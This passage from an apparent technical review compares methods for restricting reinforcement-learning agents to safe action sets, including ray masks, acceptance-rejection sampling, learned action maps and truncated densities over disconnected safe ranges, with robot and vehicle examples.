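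On the quadrotor with PPO, agents that ignored the term did slightly better than those that approximated it. The shape of the safe set may explain this. For the diagonal strip, the enclosing box is the full range, so it provides almost no correction, while the inner box misses nearly all of the strip. Box approximations work worst when controls are coupled, which is also the case that motivates using safe sets other than boxes.

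### Cheaper sampling and better-spread actions

Stolz and colleagues also made sampling faster. Their program draws from the unmasked policy up to 100 times and keeps the first safe action. It starts the random walk only if none of the draws is safe. This avoids most of the walk's computation and the very long waits that occur when a program only redraws.

Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, train the policy to propose valid actions, which keeps redrawing rejected actions practical. When an action is rejected, the agent stays in the same state and receives a penalty. The program only has to check whether each proposed action is in the safe set, so the set can have any shape. They tested the method with SAC on eight tasks, including simulated robots and bike sharing. On the four robot tasks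 they timed, one million actions took 45 to 64 seconds, compared with 67 to 303 seconds for other methods.

By the end of training, the share of valid proposals ranged from 72 per cent on one bike-sharing task to nearly 100 per cent for a four-legged robot. In the tests, a projection step handled the remaining invalid proposals. The method reduces the computation needed for sampling, but PPO would still need the normalising term, because redrawing invalid proposals produces samples from the truncated distribution.

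The ray mask has a different weakness. It concentrates actions near the middle of a long, thin safe set. Suppose two controls each range from −1 to 1, but the second is safe only from −0.1 to 0.1. Rescaling each control separately turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.05), while the ray mask shrinks both to give (0.05, 0.05). If raw actions are spread evenly over the full range, the ray mask puts two thirds of them in the middle tenth of the safe set, where the first control is between −0.1 and 0.1. The ray mask is equivalent to box rescaling only if the safe set is a box with the same centre and proportions as the full range, although *Excluding the Irrelevant* calls them equivalent whenever the safe set is a box.

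In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) reduce this crowding by stretching the ray's direction to match the shape of the safe set before measuring the distance to the set's edge. In the example, this turns the direction (0.5, 0.5) into (0.5, 0.05) and gives the same result as separate rescaling. They also squash raw actions smoothly into the full range, which avoids the aliasing that clipping causes.

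A table-tennis robot with eight joints has used the method. Every 32 milliseconds, the policy chooses a target position and velocity for each joint, and the mask limits the choice to targets the joint can reach within its physical limits. Mapping the action and planning the movement took about 25 microseconds per joint on average, so computing time is no longer a general objection to ray-type masks. In simulation, the method learned faster and returned more balls than controllers that set only one target per joint or allowed unreachable targets, but it did not aim significantly better. The real robot later beat professional players in official matches. Training used SAC. The comparison didn't include an unstretched ray mask, so it doesn't show how much the stretching contributed.

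### Safe sets in several pieces

A car facing an obstacle may be able to pass safely on the left or right but not drive straight ahead. Its safe steering angles then form two separate ranges. The ray and generator masks can't represent such a set because both require it to be convex.

In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) train two networks in sequence. The first learns to map arbitrary inputs to an even spread of allowed actions, using a model of which actions are allowed. The second, trained with PPO or SAC, then learns which inputs to give the first. In tests on a robot arm and a path-planning task, this approach did better than Lagrangian methods and projection, especially when the model was only approximate.

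However, a learned map no longer guarantees safety. A standard neural network is a continuous function, so it cannot map one connected range of inputs onto two separate ranges of outputs. If the map reaches both sides of an obstacle, some inputs must steer the car straight at it, however long the network trains. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to drones, also warns that a learned map with an approximate model cannot guarantee that the agent obeys its constraints.

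Cutting off the density outside the safe ranges avoids this problem. Suppose angles from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1 are safe, and the policy has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The left range holds 10 per cent of the original density and the right range 38 per cent, so the program picks the right range 78 per cent of the time. It then samples an angle within the chosen range. Stolz and colleagues extend this to any set that a collection of boxes can approximate, though the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of controls. They left testing this version in reinforcement learning to future work.
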